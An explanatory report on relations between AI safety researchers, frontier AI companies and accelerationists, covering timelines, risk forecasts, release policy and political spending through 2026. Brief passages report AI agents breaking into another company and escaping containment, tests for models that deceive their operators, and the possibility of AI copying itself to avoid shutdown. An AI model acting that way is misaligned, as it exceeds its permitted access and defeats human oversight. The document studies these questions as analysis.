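# Trust and cooperation between AI safety researchers, AI companies and accelerationists

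## The groups and what trust between them means

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They worry most about systems from a few frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Researchers outside these firms need their help to access models, learn about accidents and make any safety rule hold across the industry. Accelerationists want companies to develop and release AI faster, with few or no legal limits, and they oppose many of the rules that safety researchers propose.

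Relations between these groups became a central issue in American politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly of OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. According to Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, his accusations helped prompt several chief executives to call for a slowdown, which President Trump rejected. Few of the people involved fit neatly into a cautious side or an impatient one.

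### Researchers, evaluators and campaigners

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they worry about. Others have left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 paper on how superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. The field also has funding and family ties to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who founded the AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

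Independent evaluators are outside organizations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task AI agents can complete on their own, and examines companies' accounts of the risks. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who run them or pursue hidden aims. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 so that companies could share safety research and information about threats.

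The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. Both have relied largely on voluntary agreements with companies. Each began as an "AI Safety Institute" and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025.

Some campaigners want AI development to stop, either temporarily or permanently. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Senator Bernie Sanders now wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than people in every domain) and a treaty with China. Such a campaigner and a safety researcher at Anthropic may both fear catastrophe but disagree about whether the researcher's job should exist.

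The labels "effective altruist" and "rationalist" each apply to people in more than one of these groups. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money, and their donors pay for much AI safety research. Rationalists are an online community devoted to clearer thinking, and they were writing about dangerous AI years before ChatGPT. Even careful guides apply these labels differently. Texas Public Radio puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the effective altruists, while Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* puts him among the rationalists. In Xataka's account, rationalists diagnose the problem and effective altruists fund that work.

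### Company leaders

The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted executives in September 2026 by whether they wanted to slow down, speed up or something in between. It listed only Dario Amodei as wanting to slow down. He left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, has warned that advanced AI could help people make bioweapons, and has repeatedly asked for regulation. He also runs one of the companies competing to build advanced AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

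Two of his rivals were listed as having "shifted". Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and told the Senate he favoured regulation of powerful models. By mid-2025 he described progress as gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's systems broke into the software company Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, then founded xAI and spent heavily to elect a president who opposes limits on AI. In September 2026 he wrote that "Dario is right".

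Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is even harder to classify. He helped fund a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation. On 30 November he and Altman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence should become. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, co-wrote a strategy paper that describes superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. These men build the systems at issue, and their statements about the danger have changed with events, their audience, or perhaps their interests. A classification based only on their public statements will therefore need revising within months.

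### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a name that mocks effective altruism. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. "Tech Strikes Back", Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history of the movement in *The New Atlantis*, traces it to late-night conversations among engineers at large technology firms who felt stifled by bureaucracy and ashamed of their industry's reputation. Verdon wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes.

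Writing as beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon based e/acc on physics. He argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and convert it to entropy, a process the physicist Jeremy England has named dissipative adaptation. In Verdon's account, evolution is one example of this process, and intelligence is a version that works on a shorter timescale. He treated firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as another form of intelligence because it directs resources to the organisms that serve civilisation best.

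Verdon's argument against regulation starts from a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which he takes to mean that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He argues that regulation reduces variance and so slows adaptation. He also argues that regulators could not steer the system well, because they see only part of it and reason with models simple enough for people to follow. He concludes that markets should discover what a new technology is good for. He adds that e/acc owes no particular loyalty to biological life, and that nobody needs to fear a superior intelligence without consciousness, because evolution would select against it.

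The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics makes probable to what people ought to want. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the post with a story about a doctor who leaves a mother's cancer untreated because her nutrients must return to the ecosystem. Fisher's theorem doesn't justify this step, because it describes how selection changes a population, not whether the fittest firm or machine is good for anybody else.

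E/acc was hostile to AI safety from its first days. In the recorded conversation *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". Followers call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Yet the founders say they support alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, and that they object to fear guiding policy.

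It is unclear how many people hold these views. Some people in AI safety doubt that e/acc is much of a movement. They can name few notable adherents, find that the ones they meet contradict one another, and suspect that journalists keep the label alive because they need an opponent for safety researchers. But The New Atlantis lists several technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught by early 2024, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It reports that some of those listed added "e/acc" to their online names, though this takes so little effort that it is poor evidence that they accept e/acc's claims about thermodynamics.

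### Investors and officials

Richer and better-placed people want much the same policy as e/acc for other reasons, so the movement's size matters less than it might seem. Texas Public Radio calls these people the "tech right" and distinguishes them from e/acc by their nationalism. They want the United States to dominate AI and fear that regulation would let China overtake it. E/acc did not start out on the right. Its supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that The New Atlantis cites.

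Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz are the leading investors in this group. David Sacks, a venture investor who became Trump's AI and crypto czar and still advises him, dismisses calls for safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI firms use, argues that no company should ask the government for more regulation. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) ties the whole administration to an older accelerationism, a strategy of hastening the collapse of existing institutions. That is a critic's reading, and a wish for cheap permits and fast growth would explain the officials' actions equally well.

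Money is a better measure of accelerationists' influence than their number of followers. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others had put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political committee that planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, which gives them enough reason to donate even without accelerationist ideas about entropy. Anthropic also pledged $20 million to Public First, a rival group that backs stricter oversight. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on Politico, reported that supporters of regulation had spent $44.4 million on the November midterm elections and supporters of the industry had spent $27.9 million.

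The political right is divided over AI. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* reported that former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 50 other conservatives signed a letter asking the president to require government approval of powerful models before release. This is a stronger demand than many safety researchers make.

### People who fit neither camp

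Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, study harms that AI already causes, including biased facial recognition, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Gebru has also criticized the accelerationists, calling e/acc's members "absolutely bonkers" when the movement launched.

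The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but likely to spread through society at the pace of earlier inventions. They reject forecasts of both utopia and catastrophe, but Narayanan insisted in an interview with Persuasion (2026) that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take the technology seriously.

Other critics think the two supposed sides have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, objects to the belief, shared by enthusiasts and alarmists, that AI is the most transformative technology ever and that society can only adapt. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as thin philosophical cover for the industry's old impulses. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions,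 and They All Crave Power*, distinguishes people who fear far-future dangers from those alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and from others driven by profit and national security.

### Disagreement, distrust, hostility and non-cooperation

With so many groups, it helps to distinguish disagreement, distrust, hostility and non-cooperation. Disagreement is a difference in beliefs or preferred policies, and it does not imply ill will. Distrust is unwillingness to depend on another party because of doubts about its skill, goodwill or honesty. Hostility is ill will towards the people on the other side, shown by treating them with contempt, attributing bad motives to them or trying to damage their standing. Non-cooperation is conduct, such as a company refusing to let an evaluator see a model, keeping an accident secret or rejecting a rule that its rivals accept.

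Each can occur without the others. For Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed to look for common ground, although they disagree about nearly everything the title raises. In September 2026, Bannon and Sanders campaigned together for restrictions on AI while disagreeing about what the restrictions should be. People can also be hostile to each other where they agree. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder of e/acc, called work on the reliability of AI systems valuable and in the same message wished defeat on the "apocalyptoids".

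One group can distrust another without disliking it. In his November essay, Amodei calls voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient and proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same access as employees, who would check whether a company follows its own security rules. The proposal also covers his own company, Anthropic, so dislike is unlikely to explain it. Groups that like each other may also fail to cooperate. For example, two safety teams on excellent terms may not tell each other about a vulnerability because their lawyers worry about trade secrets or competition law.

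Rivals sometimes cooperate even when they are hostile to each other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how four companies put aside years of feuds in a single day to endorse a slower pace. Two months later, ynet still reported a bitter rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. An endorsement is a weak form of cooperation, because a company gives up much less by making one than by opening a model to a competitor's testers.

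### What it means to trust a company

The most useful account of trust here comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The model described individuals at work, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman later extended the definition to groups and organisations.

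Trust in this sense is different from being able to predict what someone will do. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news can predict the boss's reaction, but doesn't trust the boss and so keeps quiet. Trust is also different from cooperation. People cooperate with those they distrust when someone else would punish a betrayal, when little is at stake, or when their motives happen to match.

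Mayer and colleagues argue that trust depends on how people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether the other party has acted consistently and done what it said it would. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would still lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle. The three qualities can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know much about the other party.

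Coxon's resignation shows that someone can believe in a company's ability while doubting its concern for people. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The charge makes little sense unless the companies have the skill to build such a thing, but he was accusing them of lacking concern for the people at risk. A company's ability can also vary by domain. OpenAI can build agents capable of hacking another company, but in July 2026 it failed to contain them.

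A researcher may have complete confidence in Anthropic's engineers but none in its promise about the six-week delay. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic will make that judgment itself, although waiting puts it at a disadvantage, and smaller-scale research continues during the delay. An embedded evaluator would reduce the need for trust, because someone outside the company's chain of command could check.

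Accelerationists judge the other side in the same way. Few of them call Amodei incompetent, but they suspect that warnings of catastrophe serve to justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is a doubt about benevolence and integrity, so more proof of technical skill would not resolve it.

### The causal claim

A common explanation of poor relations in the field is that people become hostile to one another when they disagree about timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) and deployment (the use of a model inside its company or by the public). This hostility is said to reduce cooperation, especially in joint safety testing, information sharing and agreement on common standards. Much of this effect probably comes from distrust, since people who attribute bad motives to others will expect them to cheat. Distrust can also reduce cooperation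 without any hostility, sometimes for good reason.

If the first link holds, hostility should be greatest where beliefs differ most, but the podcast with Kokotajlo and Narayanan counts against this. Hostility should also come after the disagreement. The founders of e/acc count against that, because they bonded over mockery before they had written down a doctrine. If the second link holds, companies and evaluators should work together less as ill will between them grows, even when their commercial interests and the law stay the same. The effect of ill will is hard to isolate because money, elections and accidents all changed during 2026 along with the tone of the debate.

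Hostility may also be a tactic. In October 2026, *AI #189*, a newsletter by thezvi that is sympathetic to AI safety, claimed that opponents were attacking anyone associated with the field to produce "negative polarization", so that people would reject safety measures because they disliked the people advocating them. On that account, the hostility served a political aim, and disagreement about timelines played a small part. The claim comes from a partisan, and attributing bad motives to the other side is itself a sign of hostility.

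## What the groups disagree about: timelines and deployment

People who argue about AI often treat four questions as one: when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, how fast companies should release it, and who should decide. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years may look forward to it, while someone who expects it in thirty may want preparations to begin now. Two people who fear the same catastrophe may disagree about whether a government or a company should make the final decision on a release.

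### When powerful AI will arrive

A person's forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) will arrive may not reveal which group they belong to. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, described technology optimists in *Import AI 431* (2025) as people who think that AGI is possible to build and might arrive soon. He counted himself among them, and added that he had come to this position uneasily. Many accelerationists also rely on a short timeline, because a race against China is urgent only if AGI is close.

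The table below compares five people. Most of its dates come from a joint essay by two rival groups of writers, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). LeCun's risk estimate comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

| Person | Expected arrival | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | 2030, his median for "strong AGI" in November 2025 | Extinction is a real possibility |
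| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Expects very fast progress | Uneasy |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | OpenAI plans to automate its own research as fast as possible | Serious enough to propose limits on superintelligence |
| Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology" | Not soon; people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Rejects forecasts of catastrophe |
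| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who formerly led AI research at Meta | Doubts that large language models lead to it | Under 1% chance of existential catastrophe |

Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research before long, and Brockman's company is trying to do it. But Kokotajlo wants AI regulation, and Brockman has paid for campaigns against candidates who favour it. Narayanan and LeCun, unlike both men, doubt that AGI is near, and they worry less about catastrophe. A long timeline therefore suggests that a person is less worried about catastrophe, but people with short timelines may want either to speed up AI development or to slow it down.

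Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

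The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the fast end. It forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

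In a simple version of the AI Futures Project's method, the forecast date for an Automated Coder depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up coding, which is uncertain. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies today, A the factor that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and D the number of months in which U − 1 doubles. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait in months is D × log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)]. In August the group gave Kokotajlo's median estimates as U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5, which imply a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and so a date of spring 2028. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4 in an April survey, which would move the date to autumn 2027, though the group thinks employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for U, 1.04, would move the date to spring 2030.

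The gap between 2028 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because the two groups are forecasting different things. FRI's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An Automated Coder could exist years before such a system. FRI also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible and no government slowed it.

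A gap remains after these adjustments. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that only about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so someone who treats a rival's date as absurd is probably overconfident about their own.

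Some recent evidence favours the faster forecasts. FRI asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reached 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey closed. This suggests that the experts underestimated AI progress in software, though it is weaker evidence about other non-physical occupations.

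### Companies and universities

A person's workplace may influence their timeline more than their attitude to risk does. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly develops better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They had invited 182 people, whom they found through papers, conference workshops and personal contacts. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other firms or nonprofits.

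Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how hard it would be to achieve. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvement, starting with better coding, while academics were more likely to see obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance.

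The interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics said people in their field remembered a long history of broken promises, and anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. These explanations are compatible, and the study doesn't show how much each one matters. Its sample was small and not random, one author devised the categories alone, and the authors used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers for their charts.

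Even so, the company researchers in these interviews took an intelligence explosion more seriously than the academics did, and the people least worried about it were largely academics. This doesn't fit the stereotype of cautious professors and reckless engineers.

### How dangerous it will be

Estimates of the danger differ even more than timelines do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. Field surveyed AI experts to find out which beliefs underlie such gaps. He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About a tenth replied, and the final sample was 111. Most of the safety researchers came through ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

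Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Their answers tended to follow two patterns. Some respondents saw AI as what Field calls a "controllable tool". They thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Others saw AI as what he calls an "uncontrollable agent". They expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field correlated beliefs and did not sort people into groups, so most respondents could stand somewhere between the two.

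About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and industry respondents rejected that statement more firmly than academics or safety researchers did.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. One of his examples is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, although the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic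 risks overstated, but the correlation (−0.23) accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

That is weak support for the explanation, because worrying about AI may also lead people to read about it. The passages, which included one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, had no clear effect on anyone's views, but a few minutes of reading is a mild test. The survey can also show little about each profession because, judging by the group averages, it included only about seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Experts interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to reply.

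The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already run a much stronger test of whether learning the other side's arguments reduces disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project in which opponents worked together to find the source of their dispute. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the study. Its staff and other effective altruists recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, who were all specialists. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

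For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

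Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the project, that six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because of outside events, as policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

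One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

The two groups agreed closely on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about how soon after its arrival powerful AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's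 median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

FRI traced this dispute to habits of thought that predate it. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and feared that a more intelligent AI would likewise wipe out people. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. One reader of the results replied that anybody who predicts a break with history has to use such arguments, because precedent doesn't support the prediction. Another answered that if a long argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad argument. Neither reply settles the matter, since people who forecast ordinary events well may not do so for an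 unprecedented one.

The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People whose estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred may therefore want similar precautions.

The numbers themselves are also a limited guide to the disagreement. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than chance in this field. If one face of a die certainly has a star on it and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Two people who know exactly the same things about the die could give those two different figures. Differences in how Yampolskiy and LeCun treat what nobody knows could explain some of the gap between their estimates, though hardly all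 of it.

Events may persuade people when discussion doesn't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts. The scale measures importance, not danger, but the shift is notable because superforecasters in the 2023 project had barely changed their views.

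### The joint statement

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree, and both teams have also tried to find out why. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. But at a CSET workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, which the others edited until they could all accept it. Kapoor and colleagues published it that November.

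They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people. But if companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade, they agreed, the world wouldn't be normal at all. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team barely accepted this. They also thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of the decade.

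They agreed on more policy than a reader of the two original essays might expect. All of them consider alignment unsolved and want companies to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want the law to require AI developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to examine models during and after training. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

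Kokotajlo and his co-authors still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the main obstacle to progress. Kokotajlo's group expects rapid acceleration once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, so experiments inside a company couldn't produce it quickly. The two sides also disagree about how to keep a very capable system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on several forms of control besides alignment. Kokotajlo's group thinks those controls will fail as AI becomes more intelligent than people, which would make alignment essential.

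The statement shows that people with very different timelines can support many of the same rules. It is a weaker guide to relations across the field, because the two teams were already willing to talk and neither speaks for an AI company or for e/acc. The *AI 2027* team's timelines were also changing. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, and in early 2026 he moved his forecast for automated coding earlier. Forecasts that change this much within a year are a poor basis for choosing long-term allies and opponents.

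### How fast to release it

Arguments about deployment depend on whether people mean public release or use inside the company. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what companies would do with a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and a fifth expected them to release it. Those who expected companies to keep it said a company wouldn't want to help its competitors and would get more value from using scarce computing power for its own research. Those who expected release said investors want to see revenue.

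One argument for fast release is that if AI helps doctors find treatments sooner, some patients will die because a company waited. In FRI's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. According to the joint statement, people also learn about a technology's faults by using it, and defenders can use AI to prepare for cyberattacks and other threats.

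Accelerationists also argue that if a careful company holds back, a less careful one, or China, may take its place. They say a model that stays inside one company gives its owner an advantage that others can't examine or match. Six interviewees in the 2025 study feared that the first company or country to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead. On this view, wide release is itself a safety measure because it prevents any one group from gaining too much power.

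The case for slow release rests on the weakness of current tests. Both teams behind the joint statement believe that AI systems are often misaligned in ways that evaluations miss. If so, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous. A company can release a model later than planned, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the copies. Learning from mistakes works well with faulty products, but only if people survive the mistakes and can correct them. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers worried that laws, institutions or human understanding would not keep up with AI.

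Safety researchers can also reply that every company can say a worse competitor would take its place, so if the argument justified speed for one company, it would justify speed for all. That is a reason to seek an agreement to slow down together, though it is little help to a company whose rivals refuse.

How much a delay seems worth depends heavily on how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose that a year's delay would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by a tenth. By the final median estimates in FRI's 2023 project, that would be a reduction of 2 percentage points for the concerned group and 0.012 percentage points for the sceptics. The concerned group would therefore see about 170 times as much benefit in the delay, even if both groups cared equally about human life and about the patients who had to wait. Each group could easily mistake this difference in estimates for callousness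 in the other.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply best to different systems. The case for speed is most convincing for products with limited powers whose errors people can spot and fix, such as a tool that drafts text for an expert to check, and the case for caution for systems that act with little supervision or improve other AI. The joint statement makes roughly this distinction when it supports the spread of AI through the economy but opposes autonomous control of critical systems. New general models are harder to classify because they may belong in either group, depending on what they can do and who is using them.

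Keeping a powerful model from the public while using it freely inside the company may be the worst arrangement for everyone. Patients and businesses miss out on its benefits, outsiders can't find its faults, and the company may still be using it to build a stronger model. Researchers who want more caution therefore can't simply ask companies to release less.

### Who should decide

One way to take the decision away from companies is to set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. The interviewees disagreed about whether this would work. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a broad one, such as "no self-improvement", is hard to apply because programmers already use software to improve software. Some thought that enforcement would require intolerable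 surveillance. Others worried that a limit that came too early could block useful work and one that came too late would be pointless. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair argument for using a simple rule if nobody trusts the people who would apply a more subtle one.

Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their own research. According to the abstract, almost all of them favoured it, but the interviews in the paper don't support so broad a claim. Transparency has attractions for people on several sides because it doesn't require anyone to know when AGI will arrive, and it would give Narayanan and Kokotajlo better evidence about which of them is right. An accelerationist could accept it more easily than a ban, although Verdon's argument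 that markets should discover what a technology is good for implies little role for any regulator.

Outsiders can learn from a report what a company is doing, but the report gives them no power to stop it. That may satisfy people who think a bad release would merely embarrass the company, but those who believe it could kill everyone will want someone outside the company to be able to block it, and will have to decide which government or institution to trust with that power.

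## Open conflicts between the groups, 2022 to 2026

Disagreement over how fast to build AI split OpenAI before e/acc existed. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei and about 15 colleagues left the company in 2020 because they thought Sam Altman put speed before safety. They founded Anthropic, which has since competed with OpenAI for customers, staff and government contracts, so the two companies' disputes now involve business interests as well as principles.

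### Labels and the first attacks

When e/acc appeared in 2022, its supporters began calling their opponents "doomers" and "decels". The labels cover both researchers who want better tests and campaigners who want a worldwide ban, so they make moderate proposals sound extreme. Texas Public Radio notes that other factions also use "AI doomers" to sneer at effective altruists in particular.

Verdon's language was harsher. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". Verdon argued that delaying or controlling AI would leave humanity to die out on one fragile planet. He wrote that "acceleration or death are the only two options", which would put anyone who asks for a six-month delay on the side of death, whatever their reasons.

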